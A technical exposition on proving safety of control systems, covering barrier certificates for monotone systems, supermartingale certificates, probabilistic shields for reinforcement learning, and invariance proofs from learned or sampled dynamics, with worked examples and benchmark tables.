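- For every box with B(l) ≤ 0, B is also at most 0 at the next state of h under the highest disturbance.

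The third check covers the whole box. Any state s in the box with B(s) ≤ 0 is above l, so B(l) ≤ 0 and the check applies, which means B is at most zero at the next state of h. Since s is below h, its next state is below the next state of h, so B is at most zero at the next state of s too. The checks use only two corners of the box, l and h, even in 1,000 dimensions, where a box has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners.

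The method needs only a simulator that can start from any state, not the system's equations. It represents B with a network whose structure guarantees monotonicity and trains it on the corners. Once the loss is exactly zero, every check has passed and the proof is complete. Zero loss proved nothing in the earlier situation, but here monotonicity covers the states between the samples. The spike at x = 0.455 could not occur in a monotone closed loop, because it would make the next state rise and then fall as x increased.

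### A road with two segments

One of Alavi and colleagues' smaller examples is a road with two segments, each with a traffic density between 0 and 50. Cars enter the first segment at a constant rate. Both densities start at 10 or less, and the road is unsafe if either exceeds 40.

The box of states with densities up to 20 on the first segment and up to 21 on the second has its highest corner at (20, 21). One step from that corner leads to about (19.8, 20.9), which is inside the box. By monotonicity, one step from any other state in the box also ends inside it, so simulating a single step is enough to prove the road safe forever.

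The method does not determine where to draw this box. Alavi and colleagues began with four boxes, one of which covered all densities up to 40. Its highest corner, (40, 40), leads to about (41.7, 37.5), which is unsafe, so no ordinary certificate could work with these boxes. They then split the boxes repeatedly, at partly random places, and needed 103,000 boxes to certify the road with K = 1. A long look-back can make up for badly placed boxes. With K = 100, the original four were enough, and the proof took 0.05 seconds. From (40, 40), the jam on the first segment gets worse for about ten steps and then clears, and after 100 steps both densities are around 20.

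### Thousands of variables

The large benchmarks ran on a laptop, and the times are averages over ten runs:

| System | Variables | K | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators linked like a power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 13 min |
| Oscillators, all linked to each other | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 6.6 min |
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 1 min |
| Road segments | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 9 min |
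| Ribosomes moving along RNA | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 h |

Two methods that do not exploit monotonicity failed on all of these because they ran out of memory or did not finish in 12 hours. They succeeded on the population model with two variables but not with three.

The number of samples stays low partly because one box per oscillator is enough to cover all unsafe states, since a state is unsafe if at least one oscillator exceeds a limit.

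These systems are large, but at least two of them have simple invariants. For the road with 1,000 segments, the box with all densities up to 20 is an invariant that contains all the start states. From the box's highest corner, with the greatest permitted inflow, the first density falls to about 18 and the others stay at 20. For the oscillators, the links pull neighbours together, so the largest phase never grows if the controller does nothing. Both invariants have the form "the largest variable is at most c". The network that Alavi and colleagues designed suits this form because one of its branches receives only the largest variable. Two other monotone designs failed to certify the road or the populations within 12 hours. The experiments show that a large number of variables need not prevent certification, but they don't show that the method can find complicated invariants in high dimensions.

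### Which systems qualify

Alavi and colleagues list traffic, queues, chemical reactions and some models of populations and cells as monotone systems. The population models qualify only if no population harms another, and the simulated models also need a small enough time step. Someone has to establish monotonicity from the physics, because the simulator's outputs at finitely many corners can't prove it. The simulator also has to be exact. Training may fail to reach zero loss even if the system is safe.

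A learned policy can easily destroy monotonicity. In the cruise-control problem of Bacci and colleagues, the physics is monotone if the state records closeness instead of the gap, so that higher values are more dangerous. A higher speed or acceleration then never makes the next state less dangerous. But a sensible policy brakes when the cars get close, so more closeness now leads to a lower speed at the next step, and the closed loop is not monotone. When Alavi and colleagues train a controller along with B, they require the controller to be monotone too, which rules out any policy that acts more strongly to lower the state as the state rises.

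Any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, and Alavi and colleagues present this as a way to extend the method. Such an embedding typically tracks the highest and lowest corners of a box of states, so it would often have the same weakness as the rectangles for the two cars, which included crashes that could not happen.

*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) handles some of these cases by dividing the system into parts. This approach applies if each variable's effect on each other variable never changes sign. For example, if predators always reduce the number of prey, the prey's part of the model takes the negative of the number of predators as an input. A rise in this input then means fewer predators and more prey, so the part is monotone even though the whole system is not. The method trains a separate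 function for each part, then uses a matrix inequality to show that these functions together form a barrier certificate for the whole system.

A smooth cruise controller that always brakes harder as the gap shrinks could qualify, provided it does not react too abruptly to speed. A network trained without restrictions might brake less as the gap shrinks at some point, which would change the sign of the gap's effect on braking. Linear bounds on a network's gradient, like those that Vertovec and colleagues compute, could in principle show whether this happens.

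## Random disturbances and the probability of staying safe forever

The invariants and barrier certificates so far have to hold against the worst disturbance the model allows, however unlikely, which is often too strict. If a gust strong enough to crash a drone is possible but rare, a worst-case proof fails for every policy. If the model also gives the probability of each next state, we can calculate or bound the probability that a run stays safe forever. The fixed-point theory carries over almost unchanged, with functions in place of sets.

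### The fixed point for probabilities

Let V be a function that assigns every state a number between 0 and 1, and define a new function Φ(V):

- If s is safe, Φ(V)(s) is the expected value of V at the next state.
- If s is unsafe, Φ(V)(s) = 0.

A set is the special case where V is 1 on its members and 0 elsewhere. One function is below another if its value is no larger at any state. With this order the functions form a complete lattice, and Φ is monotone because raising V at any state can't lower an average. Φ therefore has a greatest fixed point by Tarski's theorem.

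This fixed point is h, where h(s) is the probability that a run from s stays safe forever. The proof starts with the function 1_S, which is 1 on safe states and 0 on unsafe ones. By the same induction as for Fᵏ(S), applying Φ to it k times gives the probability that the run is safe at steps 0 to k. These probabilities fall as k grows, and their limit is h. Also, h is a fixed point because a run from a safe state stays safe forever exactly when the rest of the run does.

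Any function u with u ≤ Φ(u) must be 0 on unsafe states, so u ≤ 1_S. By monotonicity, u ≤ Φᵏ(u) ≤ Φᵏ(1_S) for every k, and in the limit u ≤ h. Every fixed point satisfies u ≤ Φ(u), so h is the greatest fixed point. This is coinduction for probabilities. Any u with u ≤ Φ(u) is a proved lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever, and checking this inequality requires looking only at single steps.

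The function that is 0 everywhere is always a fixed point too, so we need to specify that h is the greatest one. *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (2025) discusses the opposite case, in which the probability of reaching a target is the least fixed point and there may be larger ones. For a finite system with a fixed policy, we can make the fixed point unique by finding the states that can never reach the target and setting their values in advance. In our case, we first compute νF, then set V to 1 there and solve linear equations for the remaining states.

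In a finite system, the old fixed point νF is exactly the set of states with h = 1, if Next(s) lists the states that can follow s with positive probability. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) show in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that the system leaves the set of states with h = 1 with probability 0. From any state in this set, the average of h over the next states must be 1, and h never exceeds 1, so h must be 1 at almost every next state.

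### A robot with four states

A robot is docked, driving, skidding or crashed, and only "crashed" is unsafe. A docked robot stays docked. A driving robot docks at the next step with probability 0.6 and skids with probability 0.4. A skidding robot goes back to driving with probability 0.5 and otherwise crashes. Applying Φ repeatedly gives these probabilities of staying safe for k steps:

| k | Docked | Driving | Skidding |
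|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| limit | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Every row before the limit overestimates the probability of staying safe forever, so stopping the iteration early gives no useful guarantee. To prove a lower bound, we need a function u that passes the check u ≤ Φ(u) in every state. Let u be 1 for docked, 0.7 for driving, 0.35 for skidding and 0 for crashed. Then Φ(u) is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.74 for driving and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for skidding. Neither value is below u, so a driving robot stays safe forever with probability at least 0.7. If we instead guess 0.8 for driving and 0.4 for skidding, the check fails because Φ(u) for driving is only 0.76.

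Researchers usually write this proof upside down, with B = 1 − u. The conditions are then:

- B(s) ≥ 0 for every state.
- B(s) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of B at the next state is at most B(s).

A random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is a *supermartingale*, so B is a *supermartingale certificate*. The probability of ever failing from s is at most B(s). For the robot, B is 0, 0.3, 0.65 and 1. When the robot is driving, the expected next value of B is 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26, which is below the current value of 0.3. When it is skidding, the expected next value is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, which equals the current value and so still meets the condition.

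Under an ordinary barrier certificate, B never crosses zero, whereas a supermartingale may increase in a single step, as it does when the robot skids, provided its expected value after the step is no higher than its current value.

### How long runs use up a small risk

Suppose that at each step there is a one in a million chance that somebody knocks the docked robot loose and it starts driving again. The greatest fixed point is now 0 everywhere, because the robot will eventually crash. It keeps coming loose, and each time it has a one in four chance of crashing before it docks again. However, a robot that starts docked has about a 78% chance of still being safe after a million steps.

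The same thing happens with any fixed risk per step. If the risk is one in a million, the probability of surviving a million steps is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37, so the system has about a 63% chance of failing. A cruise controller that decides ten times a second makes a million decisions in about 28 hours. After ten million decisions, the chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000, and it approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

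Könighofer and colleagues often use a finite horizon for systems with random failures, because with an infinite horizon a probabilistic shield would have to be almost as strict as one that tolerates no risk. They suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected life of the battery, or the time a safety procedure needs.

A certificate for a finite horizon can satisfy a weaker condition. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) allows the expected value of B to rise by up to c at each step. The probability of failing within T steps is then at most B(s) + cT. If B is 0.01 at the start and c is one in a million, the bound is 11% for 100,000 steps, but it reaches 100% at 990,000 steps and guarantees nothing from then on.

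### Positive probability needs an invariant

The first robot could stay safe forever with a probability of 75% because its dock was secure, which made {docked} an invariant set. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that, in general, a system has some state from which it stays safe forever with positive probability if and only if the safe set contains a nonempty consistent set, which they call a *robust invariant set*. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) similarly concluded that the safe set has to contain an "attractor".

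Suppose a finite system has N states and its safe set contains no nonempty consistent set. Then νF is empty, and from every safe state some path of at most N steps leads to an unsafe state. Let p be the smallest probability, over all safe states, of reaching an unsafe state within N steps. The probability of staying safe for m blocks of N steps is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows.

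Wu and colleagues need some assumptions to extend this to infinitely many states. The dynamics must be continuous, the safe set and the range of disturbances must be compact, and the disturbances must be independent draws that can fall near any point of their range. Without compactness the rule can fail. Consider a machine that becomes more reliable with use, with a risk of 1/4 at the first step, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Number its working states from n = 2, so that the risk in state n is 1/n². Then B(n) = 1/n is a supermartingale certificate, because

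(1 − 1/n²) × 1/(n + 1) + 1/n² × 1 = 1/n

The machine therefore has a probability of at least one half of running forever, although every state carries some risk and no invariant exists. This result depends on the machine getting safer without limit, which few real machines do.

So invariants are still needed when disturbances are random. A proof can then have two parts. Worst-case methods find an invariant set, and a probabilistic argument bounds the chance of reaching it before anything goes wrong. Wu and colleagues divide their proofs this way. For the robot, the invariant set is {docked}, and a driving robot reaches it with probability 0.75.

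### Certificates for neural policies

Zhi and colleagues train B as a neural network, for policies that are also trained networks. The randomness comes from sensor noise, which changes each state variable by at most r before the policy receives it. The method first looks for a barrier certificate that holds for every possible noise value. If that fails, it looks for supermartingale certificates that bound the probability of staying safe.

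Checking the certificate is harder than in the worst-case setting because the condition contains an average over all noise values. Zhi and colleagues divide the noise into small cells and use the largest possible value of B in each, which gives an upper bound on the average. They check the condition on a grid of states, with a margin large enough to ensure that it also holds between grid points. The margin depends on bounds on how steeply the policy, the dynamics and B can change.

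| System | Noise with a proof of safety | Next noise level tried | Failed simulations at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0 and 0.01 | 0.03 | 207 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 0.01 | 675 |
| Tora | 0 and 0.02 | 0.04 | 1,113 |
| B1 | 0 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 43 |

Tora and B1 are standard benchmarks for verifying neural controllers. The proofs for cart-pole at noise level 0.01 and Tora at 0.02 needed certificates that span two steps. Wherever the method found no proof, simulations showed real failures, so it did not miss any safe case at these noise levels.

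As the noise grew, the certified lower bounds on the probability of staying safe forever fell towards zero. This may be because, by the theorem of Wu and colleagues, the true probability is zero once the noise is so large that no invariant set withstands it. Better training cannot raise the bound in that case. Zhi and colleagues then switch to finite horizons.

They also found that many valid certificates give poor bounds, so they added a term to the training loss that pulls 1 − B towards the survival rate observed in simulation. This improved the lower bounds by 47.5% on average. Simulations are finite, so the observed survival rate may be too high a target, but this can't produce a false proof because the final check doesn't use the simulations. The check assumes that the system never leaves the bounded region in which B is defined.

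Abate and colleagues look for certificates that reinforcement learning might produce anyway. Most learning algorithms estimate a *value function*, the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Abate and colleagues prove that, for a suitable reward and a policy that meets its specification with probability 1, a constant minus the value function is a supermartingale certificate. This works for properties such as visiting a charging station again and again. It helps less with plain safety, because the proof rule already requires a set that contains the start states and that the system leaves with probability 0. The experiments used a small grid world and calculated the value functions by solving equations, so they don't show whether a value function learned by a network would pass the check.

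A certificate may also become invalid if the real disturbances differ from the modelled ones. The method in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) monitors a single stream of states during deployment and raises an alarm when it has enough statistical evidence that B no longer falls as it should. It collects this evidence over time because a single rise in B may be due to chance.

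### Limits on single actions do not limit the total

A classical shield tolerates no risk, and its local decisions together give a global guarantee. Local decisions may not give such a guarantee in a probabilistic shield that allows any action whose risk is below some limit.

Könighofer and colleagues show the problem with a system that runs for four steps. At each step the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 10%. The total risk must not exceed 10%, so the agent may take B once. Their shield allows an action if the safest continuation keeps the risk within the limit. B always passes this test, because the agent could take A from then on. The shield therefore allows an agent to take B at every step, and that agent fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%.

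The paper discusses two alternatives, forbidding B once the agent has taken it or forbidding it altogether. The first makes the shield depend on the past and tends to be conservative and hard to compute. In other systems, the second can leave an agent with no allowed action even if a safe policy exists. The paper keeps the local rule and accepts that it doesn't guarantee the total.

A common variant, the δ-shield, compares the risk of an action with that of the safest action in the same state and blocks the action if the ratio is too large. Heck, Macák and colleagues point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that this gives no guarantee on the total risk either. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a system with actions and known probabilities for their outcomes.) If the safest action has no risk, the ratio for any risky action is infinite, so the δ-shield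 blocks everything a classical shield would.

### No shield is both safe and maximally permissive

Heck and colleagues then prove that a cleverer rule cannot always remove the difficulty. A shield is *safe* if every policy, once shielded, fails with probability at most ν, and *maximally permissive* if it never interferes with a policy that already meets this limit. Classical shields have both properties when ν = 0, but for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state system for which no shield has both.

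Take ν = 0.5. From the start, the system moves to a left state or a right state with equal probability. In each of these, the agent can stop, which is safe forever, or go on, which leads to certain failure. There are four policies that don't randomise:

| In the left state | In the right state | Probability of failure | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | 0 | yes |
| go on | stop | 0.5 | yes |
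| stop | go on | 0.5 | yes |
| go on | go on | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield is maximally permissive. It must let an agent go on in the left state, because the second policy is within the limit, and in the right state, because the third policy is too. The fourth policy then passes unchanged and always fails, so the shield is not safe.

The shield receives the history of the current run and the action the agent has just chosen. If the run has gone left, the shield cannot determine from that history what the agent would have done on the right, but the total risk depends on the agent's behavior on both sides. The proof holds no matter how much computing time the shield has.

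Classical shields can always be merged, because a union of controlled invariant sets is controlled invariant, but shields with a probability threshold sometimes cannot. Here, one safe shield lets the agent go on only on the left and another only on the right, and merging them gives a shield that allows certain failure. The two branches share a single limit on the probability of failure, so allowing more risk on one leaves less for the other. In the classical case, allowing an action that is safe forever does not restrict what can be allowed on other branches.

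The greatest fixed point still exists under random disturbances. If u and w are both proved lower bounds on the probability of staying safe, so is the larger of the two at each state. This also holds when the agent chooses the actions and Φ uses the best action in each state. The best probability of staying safe is well defined, but no single list of allowed actions covers exactly the policies within a given limit.

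### Saturated shields

Two simple shields each lack one of the properties. The *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have taken the safest actions on every branch the run did not follow. It allows every policy within the limit, but in the example it also allows the fourth policy. The *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous actions on those branches. It is safe, but in the example it never allows the agent to go on.

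Heck and colleagues' main proposal, the saturated shield, lies between these. A safe shield is *saturated* if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the example, a shield could allow going on with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, and every p from 0 to 1 gives a different saturated shield. None is best, because each allows policies that the others block. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, although for systems with cycles their proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no way to compute one.

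In practice they approach a saturated shield step by step. They begin with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of choices an agent proposed, each with the history that led to it. For each choice, they calculate the highest failure probability that any policy could reach if the shield allowed that choice. They add the choice if this probability is within the limit and otherwise leave it blocked. The order matters because adding early choices may leave too little of the permitted risk for later, more useful ones.

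The shield can also learn from the agent as it runs, but only between episodes. If it updated during an episode, an agent on the left could propose continuing and the shield would allow it. In another run that began with the same shield, an agent that went right would also be allowed to continue, so the shield would again allow the fourth policy.

The experiments used four models with 15 to about 87,000 states. For each, the researchers tried an agent that ignores safety ("greedy"), a more careful one and one that acts at random. This selection compares a classical shield, a local rule that limits the added risk of each action, and the shield constructed from a log:

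| Model and agent | Limit | Failure without shield | Classical: actions allowed | Local rule: failure / allowed | Constructed: failure / allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | 12.5% | 2% | 0% / 2% | 10% / 20% |
| Power management, greedy | 5% | 47.9% | 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 5% / 85% |
| Drone, greedy | 20% | 24.0% | 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 20% / 66% |
| Larger drone model, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 20% / 74% |
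| Drone, random | 20% | 96.2% | 72% | 5.2% / 84% | 0% / 72% |

The local rule often acted either like a classical shield or like no shield at all. It did better than the constructed shield in the last two rows, but the rule doesn't guarantee this. The constructed shield always stayed within the limit and usually allowed many more actions than the classical one. It gained nothing for the random drone, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history, so permission for one history seldom applies again. A version that ignores history allowed 81% of that agent's actions, with a failure probability of 2.7%.

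About 40,000 construction steps were usually enough to get close to the final share of allowed actions. Each of the four models has a policy that never fails, so its start state lies in a controlled invariant set and a limit over unlimited time makes sense.

### Carrying the risk allowance in the state

The impossibility result applies to shields that know only the history and the current choice. If the agent also has to declare how it will divide its risk between the branches, the problem goes away. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number q to the state, the greatest probability of failure still allowed from there on. With each action, the agent also assigns a new q to every possible next state. There are two rules:

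- The expected value of the new q is at most the current q.
- The new q in each state is at least β, a proved upper bound on the risk of the safest policy from that state.

In the left-right example, q starts at 0.5. The agent can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which lets it continue only on the left. It can also assign 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5, but it can't assign 1 to both. Every policy within the limit corresponds to some way of dividing the risk, so none is excluded if β is exact.

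The safety proof reuses the supermartingale argument. In unsafe states β is 1, so q is also 1, and the first rule prevents q from rising on average. So q is a supermartingale certificate for the enlarged system, and the probability of failure is at most the starting value of q. The second rule ensures that the agent always has an allowed move.

The bound β must not be lower than the smallest possible risk. The usual way to calculate that risk is to start from zero in the safe states and iterate upwards, but stopping early gives a number that is too low and makes the shield unsafe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use algorithms that also approach the answer from above. They require that applying one more step to β never raises it, which is the condition u ≤ Φ(u) with the inequality reversed and the best action chosen in each state.

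The experiments covered six environments, with risk limits from 0.1% to 5%. The largest was a version of Pacman with one ghost, more than 100,000 states and a limit of 1%. The shield's model left out the coins, which affect the reward but not the danger. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training in all six environments. They usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded agents, and much more slowly when the shortest route was too dangerous. Two standard methods that train with a penalty or constraint also learned to be safe, but did not reliably earn a good reward.

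### When the probabilities are estimates

All of these shields need exact probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each probability with an interval estimated from samples. They require that the expected risk allowance not rise even under the worst probabilities in these intervals. They prove that every policy this shield allows is within the limit for all probabilities in the intervals. The guarantee applies to the real system if the intervals contain all the true probabilities, which they do with 95% confidence in the experiments.

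The intervals for all transitions must hold at once, so each one has to be wider. If none of 1,000 samples ended in a pit, a 95% interval for the probability of falling in extends to 0.37%. For 95% joint confidence over 1,000 such transitions, each interval extends to about 1.05%.

As with clean test runs, the upper end never reaches zero. The opponent could then give every safe state a small probability of entering the unsafe set, and over unlimited time the worst-case probability of staying safe would be zero. The shield therefore needs information that the samples cannot supply, so the researchers assume either that they know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. Under the second assumption, enough samples can rule out a transition that never occurred.

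The experiments used two versions of each of three environments, including Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist. Where a shield existed, the agents met the safety requirement, and their rewards approached those of agents whose shields used the true probabilities. Agents whose shields treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more, but frequently violated the requirement when samples were few.

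The simpler shield's failures are good evidence against it. The robust shield had no failures, but that is much weaker evidence for it, since each evaluation used only 15 episodes. By the exact version of the rule of three, 15 episodes without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 18%, with 95% confidence. The case for the robust shield therefore rests on the proof and on the two assumptions about which transitions are possible.

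## Proofs when the dynamics are learned or sampled

Every proof of invariance is about a model of the system's steps. Most of the models so far were equations derived from physics. For many machines, nobody has accurate enough equations, so engineers train a neural network on recorded steps to predict the next state. Sometimes they have no model, only a machine or simulator that they can start from chosen states.

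### Safe for fifty steps

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train policies for systems whose dynamics are modeled by a neural network. They write that researchers who want a proof for a learned policy almost always look for an invariant, and that finding one has been extremely hard for all but the simplest dynamics. They instead prove only that the first K steps are safe from every state in a given start set.

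Training lengthens the horizon gradually. The method divides the start set into small boxes. In phase k, the verifier α,β-CROWN encloses the states reachable from each box after k steps. Where an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, training continues with a penalty for the overlap. Boxes whose enclosures come close to the unsafe set at step k go into a buffer, and later phases keep training on them. Otherwise the policy might become unsafe at step 5 while it learns to be safe at step 40.

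Enclosing 40 steps at once means passing bounds through 40 copies of the policy and the dynamics, which soon uses up the memory. The method instead encloses a few steps, then starts again from the resulting box. For lane following with a 20-step horizon, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training from 186 seconds to 25. The method trains extra policies for any start boxes that remain unproved at the end, and the start state determines which policy the machine uses. For a drone with 12 state variables, a single policy was provably safe on 75% of the start boxes, and using several policies raised this to 100%.

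| Task | State variables | Steps proved | Best of six other methods | Reward (best other method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 (383) |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 (393) |
| Planar drone, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 (411) |
| Planar drone, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 (374) |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 (145) |

The comparison makes the other methods look worse than they are. A horizon counts only if the verifier can prove every start box safe for that many steps, so a single unproven box can keep the reported horizon low. In lane following, one of the other policies was provably safe for 80 steps on 99.8% of the start boxes, but its reported horizon was only 7 steps. The other methods also didn't train their policies to be easy to verify.

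Episodes last 500 steps, so the proofs cover between 3% and 16% of an episode. The only evidence for the remaining steps comes from simulation. Wu and colleagues ran each task from 10 million sampled start states and found no violations. By the rule of three, this puts an upper bound of about 3 in 10 million on the share of start states that fail. All the other methods had some violations.

A finite horizon is enough for some missions. If a drone takes 50 steps to fly past some obstacles and land, the proof only has to cover those steps, but it must show that the drone has landed by step 50 as well as that it hasn't crashed. The states in which the drone sits on the ground with its motors off form a small set that is usually easy to prove invariant. For a car that must stay in its lane for hours, 80 steps are too few, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is clearly weaker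 than invariance.

### From K steps to forever

A safety proof for finitely many steps extends to all time if every run returns to the start set. Suppose every run from the start set I is safe at steps 0 to K and is in I again at step K. Let U be the set of states that these runs visit at steps 0 to K − 1. U is an invariant for the same reason as the union of sets in the cruise-control proof, because every step from U leads either to another state in U or, at step K, back into I, which is part of U.

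For example, suppose the state (x, y) moves to (2y, 0.3x) at each step, and the safe set is |x| ≤ 3. The start square, where |x| and |y| are at most 1, is not an invariant, because one step maps it onto the rectangle |x| ≤ 2, |y| ≤ 0.3. Two steps take (x, y) to (0.6x, 0.6y), so every state that starts in the square is back in it after the second step. The union of the square and the rectangle is therefore an invariant inside the safe set.

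Bacci and colleagues' algorithm for the cruise controller uses a looser version of this test, in which the last set only has to lie inside the union of the earlier ones. A finite-horizon tool therefore needs only one additional check, that the enclosure at step K fits inside the start set.

Of the five tasks, lane following suits the argument best, because a good policy brings the car back to the middle of the lane at its target speed. A drone flying to a goal does not return to where it started. If obstacles move, their positions are part of the state, so the obstacles would have to return too. If the machine picks a new policy at each return, the state must also record which policy is active and how many steps ago the machine picked it.

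### Room for model error

The networks in these five tasks only approximate the usual equations for cars and drones, and the proofs don't account for the difference, which can grow over many steps. Suppose the model's prediction is off by at most e at each step, and one step can increase the distance between two states by up to 10%. After 50 steps, the real state may be about 1,160e from the predicted one, so an error of a millimetre per step could grow to more than a metre.

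An invariant X needs a margin for only one step. If every state within e of a predicted next state is in X, the real next state is in X too, and the same check then applies to the step after that. With a barrier certificate B, it is enough that

B(predicted next state) ≤ −L·e

for every state in X, where L bounds how much B can change per unit of distance. The real next state then has B at most zero.

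Suppose the model predicts that x becomes 0.8x, the safe set is |x| ≤ 1, and X is |x| ≤ 0.5. The predictions from X lie within 0.4 of zero, which leaves a margin of 0.1. If the model's error never exceeds 0.1, a system that starts in X stays there forever.

If the real error is larger, the proof no longer applies, but the system may still be safe. With a constant error of 0.12, a run from 0.5 leaves X at the first step but stays safe as it approaches 0.6, and a new proof with |x| ≤ 0.6 as the invariant would cover it. With a constant error of 0.25, the run goes through 0.65, 0.77, 0.87 and 0.94, and becomes unsafe at the fifth step. In both cases the run leaves X while it is still safe, which gives a warning that the assumed error bound is wrong.

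The bound e has to hold in every state of X. People usually estimate it by comparing predictions with measurements, but the largest error in a test set is weak evidence of the error in states far from the test data. A smaller invariant helps because the model only has to be accurate inside it.

### Proofs from single sampled steps

Testing single steps from all over a set can cover states near its edge that long runs from a few starts rarely visit. A long run may spend a million steps in the same small region. But finitely many single steps prove something about the untested states between them only if nearby states behave similarly.

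Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025) turn this into a proof in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*. They train a control barrier function h together with a policy, and want to show that the set where h ≤ 0 is invariant under the closed loop. They assume Lipschitz constants L_f and L_h. One step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L_f, and h changes by at most L_h per unit of distance.

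Suppose a sampled step ends in a state with h ≤ −m. A step from any state within ε of the sampled starting state then ends with h at most −m + L_h·L_f·ε, so it stays in the set if ε is at most m/(L_h·L_f). The proof is complete once such neighbourhoods cover the whole set.

The method needs fewer samples because it spaces them unevenly. A step that starts deep inside the set usually ends well inside it, so m is large and one sample covers a wide neighbourhood. In the two-variable example, a sample on the boundary covers a radius of about 0.004, and one at the deepest point covers about 0.34. Dividing the set into layers reduced the number of samples from 2.1–2.8 million to 112,000–274,000, depending on the strength of the certified condition. The check took 6 to 15 seconds on a laptop.

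The weak point is L_f. Mulagaleti and Del Prete describe a simple estimate, the largest ratio found among many sampled pairs of states, but this can only underestimate L_f. For example, in the samples, the output of the earlier one-variable policy with a spike at x = 0.455 changes by 0.2 per unit of x. But the spike rises by 0.69 within a distance of 0.005, so the true figure is at least 138. Using the sampled estimate, the method could certify a system that fails, because it would not require the much finer grid that the true bound demands and that would find the spike. Their method also assumes that there are no disturbances.

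### What a small gap can hide

Without bounds like L_f, samples support only a statement about most of the set. *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems* (2019) calls a set ε almost-invariant if a randomly drawn state has probability at most ε of being in the set and leaving it at the next step. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives a similar guarantee, with a stated confidence, for systems with actions to choose. If ε is 0.1% and the set fills a fifth of the sampled region, up to 0.5% of its states may leave at the next step.

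A guarantee of this kind may give no assurance about long runs, however small ε is, because the samples cover the set evenly while runs concentrate where the system settles. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and each step reduces its distance from 0.5 by a tenth, except that the system leaves the interval from any state within 0.0005 of 0.5. These faulty states make up only 0.1% of the interval, and 1,000 random samples would miss them all 37% of the time. But every run heads for 0.5, so it reaches a faulty state within 66 steps and then leaves. The greatest fixed point is therefore empty, although 99.9% of states pass the one-step test.

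Even when the samples are random, Lipschitz bounds can extend a guarantee from almost all states to all states, with a stated confidence. Mulagaleti and Del Prete require each sampled step to pass with some margin. If all the samples pass, then with high confidence the states that lack this margin fill only a small volume. A small volume can't contain a large ball, so each of these states is close to one that has the margin. The Lipschitz bounds then imply that the states without the margin also stay in the set.

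This argument needs many more samples as the number of variables grows. Reducing the radius of the largest possible ball by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many samples with two variables and a million times as many with six.

### Choosing a set and certifying it with the same data

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) considers systems with random transitions whose probabilities are unknown. It assumes that the probability of landing in any given region is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, so only the weights are unknown, and regression can estimate them. The method can therefore use data from one state to estimate probabilities at others, whereas the robust shields of the previous section estimate each transition separately.

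The algorithm looks for a set of states from which some policy can keep the system in that set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. It starts with the safe set and repeatedly removes states for which a cautious estimate of this probability is below 1 − ε. Like the recursions for greatest fixed points, it stops when there are no more states to remove.

The confidence bounds apply to a set chosen before the data were collected. Here the data determine the set, and the recursion tends to keep states whose estimates are too high by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore collect a second, independent dataset and use it only to check the final set. Each later update of the set needs fresh data.

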